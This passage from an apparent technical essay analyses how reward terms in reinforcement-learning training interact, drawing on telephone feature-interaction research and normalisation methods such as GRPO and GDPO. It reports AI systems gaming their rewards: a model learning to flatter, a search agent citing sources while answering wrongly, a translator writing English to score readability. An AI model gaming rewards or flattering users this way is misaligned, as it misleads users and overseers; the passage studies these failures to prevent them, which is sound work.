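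Four runs are enough to calculate how much the two terms depend on each other. Execution alone changed accuracy by −2.57 points and parsing alone by +5.13. If these effects simply added up, the model with both terms would score 66.15 − 2.57 + 5.13 = 68.71. It actually scored 98.57, which is 29.86 points higher. In general, the calculation is

I = Y₁₂ − Y₁ − Y₂ + Y₀

where Y₀ is the result with neither term, Y₁ and Y₂ are the results with one term each, and Y₁₂ is the result with both. If I is zero, each term has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

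Statisticians call I an interaction, but a feature interaction also requires a failure. Here the large positive value means that the two terms worked better together than their separate effects would predict. The harmful effect appears elsewhere in the table, in accuracy on queries that need one call. If the developers had required 90% accuracy on those queries, the reward with only the format and answer terms would have met the requirement, and adding the execution term would have violated it.

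When Kulkarni and colleagues removed a term, they redistributed its weight among the remaining terms. This complicates the comparison because the four rewards differed in their weights as well as their terms.

### What leave-one-out runs miss

A common kind of ablation removes one term at a time from the full reward. In the tool-use experiment, removing execution lowered accuracy by 27.29 points and removing parsing lowered it by 34.99. These losses sum to 62.28 points, although adding both terms had raised accuracy by only 32.42. Someone who saw only the leave-one-out results would think execution added 27 points, and would not learn that adding it without parsing had slightly lowered accuracy.

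Leave-one-out runs can also miss a problem entirely. Suppose the developers in the flattery example double the weights of approval and warmth. Each now gives the flattering answer 0.24 extra points, which is enough to outweigh its loss of 0.20 on correctness. The answer with the higher score is:

| Terms in the sum | Original weights | Doubled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Frank | Frank |
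| Correctness and approval | Frank | Flattering |
| Correctness and warmth | Frank | Flattering |
| All three | Flattering | Flattering |

With the doubled weights, either approval or warmth alone is enough to favour the flattering answer, so removing only one of them makes no difference. A developer who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither term caused the flattery. For the same reason, removing changes from the GPT-4o update one at a time might not have identified the cause of its sycophancy.

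With two terms, the missing run is the one with neither, which completes the set of four. With many terms, the developer can add each one to the base reward separately, and can remove as a group any terms that seem to reward the same behaviour. The screening table described earlier should already mark these terms.

The developer should also calculate I from what the trained model does, not from its reward. Because the reward is a sum of terms, I is always zero when calculated from it. With the original weights, the flattering answer's lead over the frank one is −0.20 with correctness alone, −0.08 with either added term, and +0.04 with both, so the formula gives 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08 − 0.20 = 0. But if the model always picks the higher-scoring answer, its rate of flattery is 0% with correctness alone or with either added term, and 100% with both, so I is 100 percentage points.

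### Adding terms in sequence

Some experiments start with one reward term and keep adding more. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) did this with a program that trades euros against dollars. The first version of the reward, r1, rewarded only profit, and the last, r7, had 11 terms. In r7, profit after costs had a weight of 1, and most of the other terms were small penalties for things like frequent trading, high borrowing and falls in the account's value.

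| Version | Sharpe ratio | Total return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.412 | 27.79% | 10.48% |
| r2 | 0.237 | 12.20% | 8.60% |
| r3 | 0.638 | 41.20% | 5.44% |
| r4 | 0.687 | 43.21% | 5.68% |
| r5 | 0.589 | 41.74% | 4.12% |
| r6 | 0.410 | 24.58% | 7.70% |
| r7 | 0.765 | 57.09% | 2.31% |

The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to how much the return fluctuates. The ratio fell, rose, fell again and then reached its highest value with the full reward. Saidd attributed this pattern to interactions among the terms.

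The experiment shows that a developer cannot judge a reward by stopping at the first addition that makes things worse, since five better versions followed r2. But an uneven sequence is weak evidence of an interaction, because adding terms that always help and terms that always hurt also produces rises and falls. Saidd would have needed runs with different subsets of the terms to show that those added at r2 did harm only in combination with profit or with each other. The paper does not list which terms r2 to r6 contain, so readers cannot work this out from the results either.

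Saidd trained each version with a single random seed and evaluated it on the price data used for training, and so described the results as directional evidence. In another of the paper's comparisons, reducing the program's possible actions from ten to three, with the training settings otherwise matched, raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.765 to 2.433 and lowered the total return from 57% to 33%. That change in the ratio is far larger than any difference among the seven rewards, so the best reward for one set of actions may not be the best for another.

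### Random seeds and cost

A random seed determines the chance elements of a training run, such as the model's initial weights or the outputs it samples. The four-run calculation is especially sensitive to chance variation because it combines the noise from four results. If accuracy varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of σ, then the standard deviation of I is

√(σ² + σ² + σ² + σ²) = 2σ.

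With n seeds for each version, it falls to 2σ/√n. For a simple comparison of two single runs it is about 1.4σ.

Kulkarni and colleagues do not report repeated seeds for their four runs, but their interaction of 29.86 points is too large to dismiss easily. The standard deviation between runs, σ, would have to be about 7.5 points for the interaction to be only two standard deviations from zero. The overall drop of 2.57 points after adding execution is much less certain, because a σ of about 0.9 points would bring it that close to zero. The 7-point drop on one-call queries and the behaviour in the logs are better evidence that the execution term did harm.

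Each of their runs took about 40 GPU-hours, or 20 hours on two GPUs. Repeating the four runs with five seeds would take 800 GPU-hours. Testing all 66 pairs of 12 terms this way would require 79 versions of the reward, including the base. With five seeds each, that is 395 runs and 15,800 GPU-hours. Even a fairly small model needs this much compute, so the pairs have to be filtered before testing.

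A better choice of runs can reduce the number needed. With five terms there are 32 possible combinations, and a standard experimental design uses 16 of them to estimate all ten pairwise interactions. Each run contributes to every estimate, so the estimate for each pair is as precise as one from repeating the four-run experiment with four seeds, which would take 16 runs for one pair alone. This works only if interactions among three or more terms are negligible, and the example with the candour term shows how that assumption can fail. Six runs from a covering array may reveal that something fails, but they are too few to estimate 45 separate interactions.

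Developers can also experiment on a smaller model or train for less time, but a larger model may exploit the combination in a way that the smaller one missed. Kulkarni and colleagues used only one model size, so their results don't show whether the interaction grows or shrinks with size.

### Situations outside the tests

Running more seeds makes a result more reliable only for the situations tested. The delivery robot with a weight of 4 on close passes behaved well in its training building, and would have done so with any number of seeds. The developers would have found the conflict only by trying a building where the shortcut saved more time.

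Searching for such situations, as Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did, would probably help here. A reward has no integration component with branches to cover, but it can produce a close equivalent of an unsafe override. Suppose a model gives a flattering answer that violates the correctness requirement, and the developer scores it and some alternatives on every term, as in the screening described earlier. If a frank answer scores higher on correctness but the flattering one has the higher total, the other terms have outweighed the correctness term. If the flattering answer scores higher on correctness, the fault is in the correctness term. A program could change the prompts step by step to look for cases where a violating answer comes closer to having the highest total.

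To confirm that the combination taught the model to flatter, the developer would still have to retrain it without the suspected reward terms, whereas the car researchers could rerun a feature on its own in minutes.

A search is also limited to what its designers let it vary. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues simulated one pedestrian, one car ahead and one sign, either a stop sign or a speed limit sign. They varied fog but not rain or snow. Their search could not have found a failure that required two pedestrians, however long it ran.

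## Designing terms so that they cannot interfere

Some telephone engineers restricted how developers could build features so that certain interactions could not occur. In this approach, a service architecture limits designers to "safe" arrangements of features. Testing and model checking, by contrast, are used to look for interactions in a combination that already exists. Calder and colleagues saw restricting the design as one of two trends in the software engineering work they reviewed, the other being filtering.

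### A telephone call as a chain of boxes

In December 1996, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave conceived one such architecture, Distributed Feature Composition (DFC), which Juarez Dominguez and colleagues later checked with Spin. Each feature is a separate program, called a box, and every call passes through a chain of boxes. The idea comes from an older software design, pipes and filters, in which data flows through a series of independent steps. Telephone signals can start at either end of a call or in the middle, so each link between two boxes works like a small telephone call that carries signals both ways.

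Suppose A, who has call screening, calls B, who forwards calls to C when busy. In simplified form, DFC builds the call like this:

1. A's telephone sends out a setup signal that gives A as the source and B as the target. A program called the router receives it.
2. The router finds that A subscribes to screening and sends the signal to a screening box.
3. B is not on A's list, so the box sends the signal on unchanged.
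4. The signal carries a history of the boxes it has passed. The router therefore moves on to B's features and sends the signal to a forwarding box.
5. The forwarding box tries B's telephone. If a busy signal comes back, the box changes the target to C, and the router extends the chain to C.

Bond, Cheung and colleagues set out the rules for boxes in *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*. Every box is optional. A box must perform its function without help and without depending on what is at the other end of its calls. When it has no function to perform, nobody on the call should be able to tell it is there. It can influence the rest of the chain only through tightly limited changes to the setup signal, such as the new target in step 5.

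The order of the boxes decides some conflicts. Suppose B has both forwarding on busy and voice mail. When B's line is busy, the busy signal travels from B's telephone back towards the caller and first reaches the box nearest the telephone. If that box is voice mail, it answers the call, and the forwarding box never receives a busy signal. Engineers can reverse the result by changing the router's order of precedence, without editing either feature. This is one way to implement the priority rule that Zave described for busy lines.

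The design rules out interactions in which one feature changes another's data, or in which the outcome depends on whose software responds first, but it does not rule out conflicts between the features' purposes. If C is on A's screening list, the five steps above still connect A to C. The screening box checked B's number, the only one it received, and because it is independent of the other boxes, it gets no information about the change of target. A second screening check after forwarding would only make B's forwarding fail instead, as in the model-checking example. Bond and colleagues also analysed interactions during design, while they were still writing the requirements and the code.

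### Eleven features in two months

AT&T used DFC in CallVantage, its first public internet telephone service. According to the project's own history, *Distributed Feature Composition*, the team delivered eleven advanced features for the first customer trial two months after starting, and the service later reached 100,000 customers. One feature let a subscriber move a call to another telephone midway, and another connected ten people. A typical call between two subscribers passed through about 20 boxes.

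Bond and colleagues reported very few bugs in the feature code and said that features in later releases had been easy to add. Most maintenance problems came from connecting to other internet telephony equipment, which was still immature. The team later built AT&T's internal teleconferencing service, which carried millions of user minutes each working day.

The main drawback was speed, which the team struggled with throughout the project, though DFC eventually performed as well as the alternatives. Bond and colleagues called DFC "a radical and unpopular technology" within the industry, because it put modularity ahead of performance and industry standards. The SIP Servlet standard, which covers programs that handle internet calls, later incorporated DFC. Oracle's *Composing SIP Applications* describes a commercial server that fully implements the standard's process for selecting and combining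 applications.

This is a better industrial record than most feature interaction methods have, but it comes from the people who designed the architecture, and nobody built the same service another way for comparison. Before CallVantage, Calder and colleagues had listed DFC among the few approaches tried at industrial scale, but they thought the published evidence on software engineering approaches in general was too limited to support strong conclusions.

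### Limited extension points

Designers can also separate features by limiting what each one can access. Kästner and colleagues give the example of WordPress, where each plugin changes one part of a page, such as the post or the links in the header. Plugins that change different parts do not interfere, although WordPress does not strictly enforce this separation. The weather and smiley plugins described earlier interfered because both changed the post.

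Android enforces its limits more firmly, largely preventing apps from reading each other's files, internal state or screen output. Apps communicate through channels controlled by the operating system, which can block an app from making a phone call without permission. Kästner and colleagues noted that designers rarely want complete isolation, since components often need to work together. A few controlled channels let components do this while leaving fewer places to check for interactions.

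In both DFC and Android, a program outside the features keeps them separate. Reward designers have no such program, but they can restrict the form of a reward term or the cases in which it applies. These methods come from separate research, so treating them as counterparts to feature isolation is an inference.

### Hints that cancel out

Developers often add a reward term only to help the system learn. A robot rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never reach it by chance, so its designers also reward progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can change what the system ends up doing. In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle earned a reward for driving towards its goal but no penalty for driving away. It learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius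 of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added terms are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how close s is to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the agent gains points when the potential rises and loses the same number when it falls back. Over a whole trajectory from s₀ to s_T, the extra rewards add up to

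[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If all routes from s₀ end in the same state, they all receive the same total extra reward, so the best route stays the same.

Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a short track of four positions and a goal. Each move along the track costs 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. One version of the reward adds 3 points for every forward move along the track. Another uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, so that a forward move gains 3 points and a backward move loses 3. The totals for three routes from the first position are:

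| Route | Original reward | Bonus for forward moves | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step forward and back first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten steps forward and back first | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the simple bonus, each forward-and-back detour gains a point, so the bicycle scores more by never finishing. The potential-based term adds exactly 9 points to every route, so their order doesn't change. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to terms that were not potential-based. The bonus in the boat race had the same defect, because the boat gained points for hitting a block and lost none for circling back to it.

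With discounting, the extra total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first part shrinks towards zero as the trajectory gets longer, provided the potentials are bounded. A more general way to state the result uses Q(s, a), the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. With the added term, this becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The term subtracts the same amount from every action available in s, so it cannot change which action is best. The equation holds for any policy, so a policy that was within one point of the best remains within one point of it.

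The result requires a Markov decision process and a potential that depends only on the state, although *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) lists later versions that let the potential depend on the action or the time step. If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state that offers no further reward. For the equation above to hold exactly, that state must have potential zero. Klassen's goal has potential 9 instead, which adds the same 9 points to every finished route. But if a task can end in several ways, such as success or a crash, the endings need equal potentials, or the difference between them becomes a new incentive.

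The guarantee holds however the environment responds to the agent's actions. Giving the delivery robot extra points from a potential based on its distance to the destination could not change which route was best in any building, including buildings the designers had never seen. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of added term may change the best policy unless the designer assumes more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* found that potential-based terms remain the only safe additions even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the environment.

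The sum of two potential-based terms is also potential-based, with potential Φ₁ + Φ₂. A dozen teams could therefore each add such a term without checking the others', and the combined terms could not change the best policy. DFC has no guarantee quite this strong, since two of its boxes can still have conflicting purposes.

Potential-based terms have this guarantee because they cannot add a goal of their own. If a developer rewrote user approval in this form, a chatbot would gain points as each new sentence made its answer more pleasing. But every finished answer would need the same potential, so the chatbot would lose all those points when it finished. The term could not favour one finished answer over another, as an approval term should. The penalty for close passes can't take this form either, because it is meant to change the robot's route. In some algorithms, adding a potential-based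 term is equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is, which fits the term's role as a hint.

The theorem also does not ensure that training finds the best policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping terms that lack the theorem's guarantee. Engineers apparently accept the risk that these terms change the best policy, as long as the robot learns to walk.

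### Rewards that depend on a correct answer

For terms that are meant to change behaviour, a developer can use gating, which makes the secondary terms count only when the main one is satisfied. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, one practitioner's account of training runs on a small budget, Verma (2026) describes using gating to repair a failed reward.

Verma trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Rewarding correct answers alone did not make the model search well, so Verma used a weighted sum of five terms:

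| Term | What it scored | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1 (F1) | Adds |
| Grounding | Whether the retrieved passages supported the answer | Adds |
| Cost | Number of searches and turns | Subtracts |
| Redundancy | Repeated or similar searches | Subtracts |
| Action validity | Search commands with errors in them | Subtracts |

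At training step 500, the model's answers exactly matched the reference answers on about 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, its grounding score had reached about 88% and its training reward was about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, its outputs reached the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma concluded that the weighted sum itself was at fault. Each term added to the score whether or not the answer was right, so the model could score well by searching often and citing its sources while getting the answer wrong. The log for step 1,000 fits only part of this explanation, since it shows about one search per question. A large enough weight on correctness would stop any completely wrong answer from outscoring a right one, so Verma went too far in arguing that new weights would only move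 the loophole. But to choose that weight, a developer would have to know how much the other terms could add, and the model might still learn to earn easier points at a slightly higher risk of error.

The repair multiplied the other four terms by a gate. If F is the F1 score and B is the weighted total of those terms, the new reward was

R = F + F·σ(F)·B, where σ(F) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), with F as the exponent.

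The multiplier F·σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Some invented values of B show what this changes:

| Answer | F | B | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with good searches | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Right, with mediocre searches | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partly right, with good searches | 0.7 | 1 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| Wrong, with very wasteful searches | 0 | −1.5 | −1.50 | 0 |
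| Right, with very wasteful searches | 1 | −1.5 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

The gate removes the reward for a wrong answer with good searches, which was the failure Verma had seen. But a partly right answer can still score higher than a fully right one, so the model can trade some correctness for better searches. The gate also cancels penalties when the answer is wrong, so in the last two rows a right answer now scores lower than a wrong one. To prevent this, the designer has to keep the total penalties on a right answer below about 1.37 points (1 divided by 0.73).

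Verma preferred this smooth gate to one that opens only for right answers, partly to keep the reward differentiable. That reason is weak because training algorithms of this kind do not differentiate the reward. Verma's better reason is that a smooth gate gives the model some credit for good searches when its answer is nearly right.

Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped once the gate was in place, but the failure of the weighted sum is better documented than the size of the improvement. In a comparison run without the gate, the model "survives but worse", so gating seems to have improved training without being essential. The run that rewarded only correctness collapsed, with the model issuing many useless searches. Verma also tried to remove individual terms, but the run without the grounding term ran out of memory, the run without the cost term stopped early, and the run without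 the redundancy term had not started. Two evaluations of the best version, each with 500 questions per data set, gave average accuracies of about 31% and 23%, and Verma could not reconcile them.

Gating also requires a model that sometimes answers correctly. If nearly every answer scores zero on correctness, the gate stays closed and the model learns nothing from the other terms. Verma suggests first training such a model on worked examples, or giving partial credit.

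*LANG* (2026), a method for training models to reason in many languages, uses a stricter gate. The model earns 1 point if its reasoning and answer are in the language of the question, its output has the required format, and the answer is correct. Otherwise it earns 0. A model that reasons in English about a question in another language therefore earns nothing, whereas a weighted sum would still give it the points for a correct answer. The drawback, as with the robot that earns its single point only by meeting both requirements, is that a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

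Verma's gate would also fix the earlier example of frank and flattering answers. In a plain sum of all three terms, the flattering answer won by 1.84 to 1.80. If correctness gates approval and warmth, the frank answer wins, with a score of 0.80 + 0.55 × 1.00 = 1.35 against 0.60 + 0.39 × 1.24 = 1.08. This works because flattery made the answer less correct, so the gate would not help with an unwanted habit that leaves answers correct.

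### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of that kind. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked staff to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

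The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation linked them to Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

During training, a separate reward signal encouraged the Nerdy style. OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the data sets it audited, this signal tended to score outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than outputs for the same task that didn't. The designers wanted playfulness but had unknowingly rewarded one particular form of it.

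This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses, but a third of the mentions came from other responses. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Staff tracked the rate of creature words over the course of training and found that it rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though it started much lower without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this more directly, since something else in training could have raised both rates.

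The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate given responses. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for this stage. Once the reward had made goblins more common, some of those examples contained goblins, and training on them made a model more likely to mention goblins too. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

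OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the words.

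The reward signal was faulty even within the Nerdy condition, because nobody had asked for goblins there either. The case is therefore mainly one of reward misspecification, and OpenAI's account does not identify two sound terms that failed together. It is relevant to prevention because the designers had limited the term to one condition, but its effect spread beyond that condition.

### Terms that share parameters

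In DFC, a subscriber who does not have call forwarding has no forwarding box in the chain, so that feature cannot act on the subscriber's calls. The Nerdy condition controlled only which responses the reward signal scored. Each score then changed the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model uses the same parameters with and without the Nerdy prompt. Reward terms that train the same parameters have no boundary between their effects like the one software can enforce between features.

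This is why the screening table described earlier keeps pairs of terms that never score the same response. Gating has the same limit, because it controls which answers earn a reward, but what the model learns from those answers can change how it responds to other questions.

Developers can at least test for leakage. At several points during training, they can take each term that applies only under some condition and measure the behaviour it rewards on prompts outside that condition. OpenAI did this after the goblins had spread. To do it earlier, developers would need some idea of which behaviour to count, and few would have thought to count goblins. A more general test would compare which words become more common with the condition and without it.

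A firmer boundary would need separate parameters. Verma's search agent used LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. A company could train a personality as such an add-on and load it only for users who choose it. Removing the add-on would restore the original model exactly, much as a telephone company can switch off call forwarding. However, the default model could not benefit from anything useful learned in the add-on. The separation would also fail if developers trained the default model on the personality's outputs, so they would have to record which examples came from it and keep them out of the shared training data.

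## How adding and normalising rewards creates conflicts

Telephone features with compatible purposes could still interfere because a telephone can send only a few signals. A brief press on the hook answers the second call under call waiting but adds another person under three-way calling, so a subscriber with both features has one signal for two requests. Reward terms are even more constrained, because the training algorithm usually receives a single number however many terms score a response. The arithmetic that produces this number can leave one term with almost no effect or give another far more influence than its weight suggests.

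### One number for each response

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often 4 or 16. The developer's code scores each response on every term and adds the scores to get a total, R. GRPO then calculates the response's advantage:

A = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

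Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage causes a larger change.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that dividing by the standard deviation discards information. Suppose the model writes two responses and there are two yes-or-no terms, each worth 1 point. If one response satisfies neither term and the other satisfies one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better response instead satisfies both terms, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71, so the better response gets the same advantage for satisfying both terms as for satisfying one.

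The same division can let a minor term determine the advantages entirely. Suppose the model is trained on the earlier reward, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.001 per word, and it writes two correct answers of 300 and 310 words. Their totals are 0.70 and 0.69, and their advantages are +0.71 and −0.71, as large as they would be for a right answer and a wrong one. The low weight on brevity keeps a ten-word difference from outweighing correctness, but it doesn't limit the effect of brevity when the answers are tied on correctness. As the model masters more prompts, more groups will contain only correct answers.

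Terms that oppose each other can also produce nearly equal totals. If three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one term and 0, 0 and 0.99 on another, their totals are 1, 1 and 0.99. GRPO's normalisation magnifies the 0.01 difference into advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) cites this amplification of noise as one reason GRPO can become unstable with several rewards.

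### The term with the largest spread

A term's influence also depends on how much its scores vary within a group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated the correlation between each term and the final advantage for very large groups. If the terms are unrelated to one another, it is

correlation = standard deviation of the term / standard deviation of the total.

If two uncorrelated reward terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The first term's correlation with the sum is 0.20 and the second's is 0.98, so training optimises almost entirely for the second term, even if the developer gave them equal weights.

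Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained models to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward term measured the translation's accuracy and the other its readability. Under GRPO, a small Llama model began avoiding difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

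The readability term was part of the problem because it gave English text nearly the maximum score. But Ichihara and colleagues kept both terms and changed only how they combined them, normalising each one separately before adding. The judge then preferred the trained model 68.8% of the time.

### Normalising each term separately

GDPO, which Nvidia researchers published in January 2026, uses the same idea. For each term it subtracts the group's mean score on that term and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. It then adds the results, with weights if the developer wants them:

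A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

The response that wins on one term has a summed advantage of 0.71, and the response that wins on both has 1.41. A final step then rescales these sums across the whole training batch so that adding terms does not keep making the updates larger.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool use, mathematics and programming. The tool-use reward had a term for correct calls and one for format. The mathematics reward had a term for correct answers and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). These are some of the results, in per cent, including the AIME mathematics competition:

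| Task and model size | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | 17.88 | 30.18 | 32.81 |
| | Correct format | 4.74 | 76.33 | 80.66 |
| AIME, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Too long | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, 7 billion | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The tool-use figures are averages over five runs. On AIME, both methods shortened the answers but lost some accuracy, and GDPO lost less. Across three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and less accurate in four, and it produced fewer overlong answers in all 15. With three reward terms for programming, the two methods' programs passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its responses were less often too long.

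Leaving out GRPO's division did not work. It gives the two cases in the small example different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1, but in the tool-use experiment the model never learned the format, scoring 0%. The correctness term ranged from −3 to 3 and the format term only from 0 to 1. Under GRPO, the model may have learned the format mainly from groups tied on correctness, where the division magnified small differences.

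Normalising terms separately cannot resolve a direct conflict between them. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one term and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group. With equal weights, GDPO gets none either, contrary to what they say, because the second term's normalised scores are exactly the negatives of the first's and the two sets cancel.

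### When terms rise and fall together

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, published that September, looked more closely at what GRPO divides by. For two terms, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is

Var(R₁ + R₂) = Var(R₁) + Var(R₂) + 2Cov(R₁, R₂).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if responses that score well on one term also tend to score well on the other, and negative if they tend to score badly on the other. With more terms, the variance of the total includes a covariance for every pair. Large terms that rise together therefore increase the divisor and shrink every advantage in the group, including the part that comes from the small terms.

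In their worked example, four responses are scored on three terms. The first two terms have a correlation of 0.98. The third is only weakly related to them and varies on a much larger scale. Its variance is 91.1% of the total's variance, so it almost entirely determines the divisor used for normalisation.

CorrGRPO replaces each covariance in the divisor with the corresponding correlation, which lies between −1 and 1 whatever the scale of the terms. In the example, this makes all four advantages about 1.7 times as large but leaves their proportions unchanged, because CorrGRPO still adds the raw scores in the numerator. The method changes how much each prompt counts in training, but not which of its responses training reinforces, so a large term can still outweigh a small one.

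Applying each method to the two-response example shows how they differ:

| Method | Totals 0 and 1 | Totals 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | ±0.71 | ±0.71 |
| GRPO without the division | ±0.5 | ±1 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | ±0.71 | ±1.41 |
| CorrGRPO | ±0.5 | ±0.5 |

CorrGRPO gives no extra credit to the response that earns both points, because the two terms are perfectly correlated in that group and the larger divisor offsets the second point. GDPO counts the second point as another success. The better treatment depends on what the terms measure. A program that passes its tests must already have compiled, so a point for compiling adds little. But a correct answer may not be polite, so a point for politeness adds new information.

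Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes on seven reward terms, then averaged their pass rates over four test sets. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.28% after GRPO, 48.88% after GDPO and 51.49% after CorrGRPO. At the three smaller sizes, GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO, while CorrGRPO beat GRPO by between 0.8 and 2.3 points. One drawback of CorrGRPO's formula is that multiplying every term by ten also makes its advantages ten times larger, whereas GRPO's stay the same, so the developer has to choose the overall scale with care.

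### A bound on the cost of separating terms

Covariance also appears in a theorem about how much a developer could lose by treating terms separately. Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, compared two ways of training a model that handles images and uses tools. One applies GRPO to the weighted sum of K terms. The other applies GRPO to each term and then adds the K objectives, much as GDPO does without its batch step. With G responses per group, their bound on the loss from the second method is

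loss ≤ [K(K − 1)/2G] × Σ wᵢwⱼ|Cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)| + [(K − 1)/G] × σ²

The sum covers every pair of terms. The last quantity, σ², measures how much the advantages from a single term differ from those of the whole reward. For two terms, the bound is (w₁w₂|Cov(R₁, R₂)| + σ²)/G.

The theorem assumes that the objective changes smoothly with the model's parameters, that the estimated direction of improvement is right on average and has limited noise, that tool calls nest only to a fixed depth, and that every term lies between 0 and 1. The loss is measured on GRPO's own objective, so a small loss means that separate training comes close to GRPO. This does not count in favour of separate training where GRPO itself neglects a term.

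The bound is also open to doubt. It shrinks to zero as groups grow, whereas Ichihara and colleagues found that the two kinds of normalisation weight terms differently even in infinitely large groups. In simulations, Adams and colleagues reported that the loss fell from 0.142 to 0.002 as the terms' "alignment" rose from −0.5 to 0.9. But they define alignment as the sum of the weighted covariances divided by the variance of the total. That variance contains the same sum twice, plus the variance of each term, so alignment must stay below 0.5 and cannot be 0.9. The bound also uses the size of each covariance but ignores its sign, so it does not explain why separating positively related terms should cause little loss. At most, the simulations suggest that separating terms causes more loss when they conflict, and the formula is not reliable enough for setting weights.

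### Why Verma's runs failed

Verma normalised each of the five reward terms separately for the search agent described earlier. Verma's own method is also called GDPO but differs from Nvidia's. None of the four versions tried beat the agent trained on the correctness-gated sum. The first failed, the second was unstable, the third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250.

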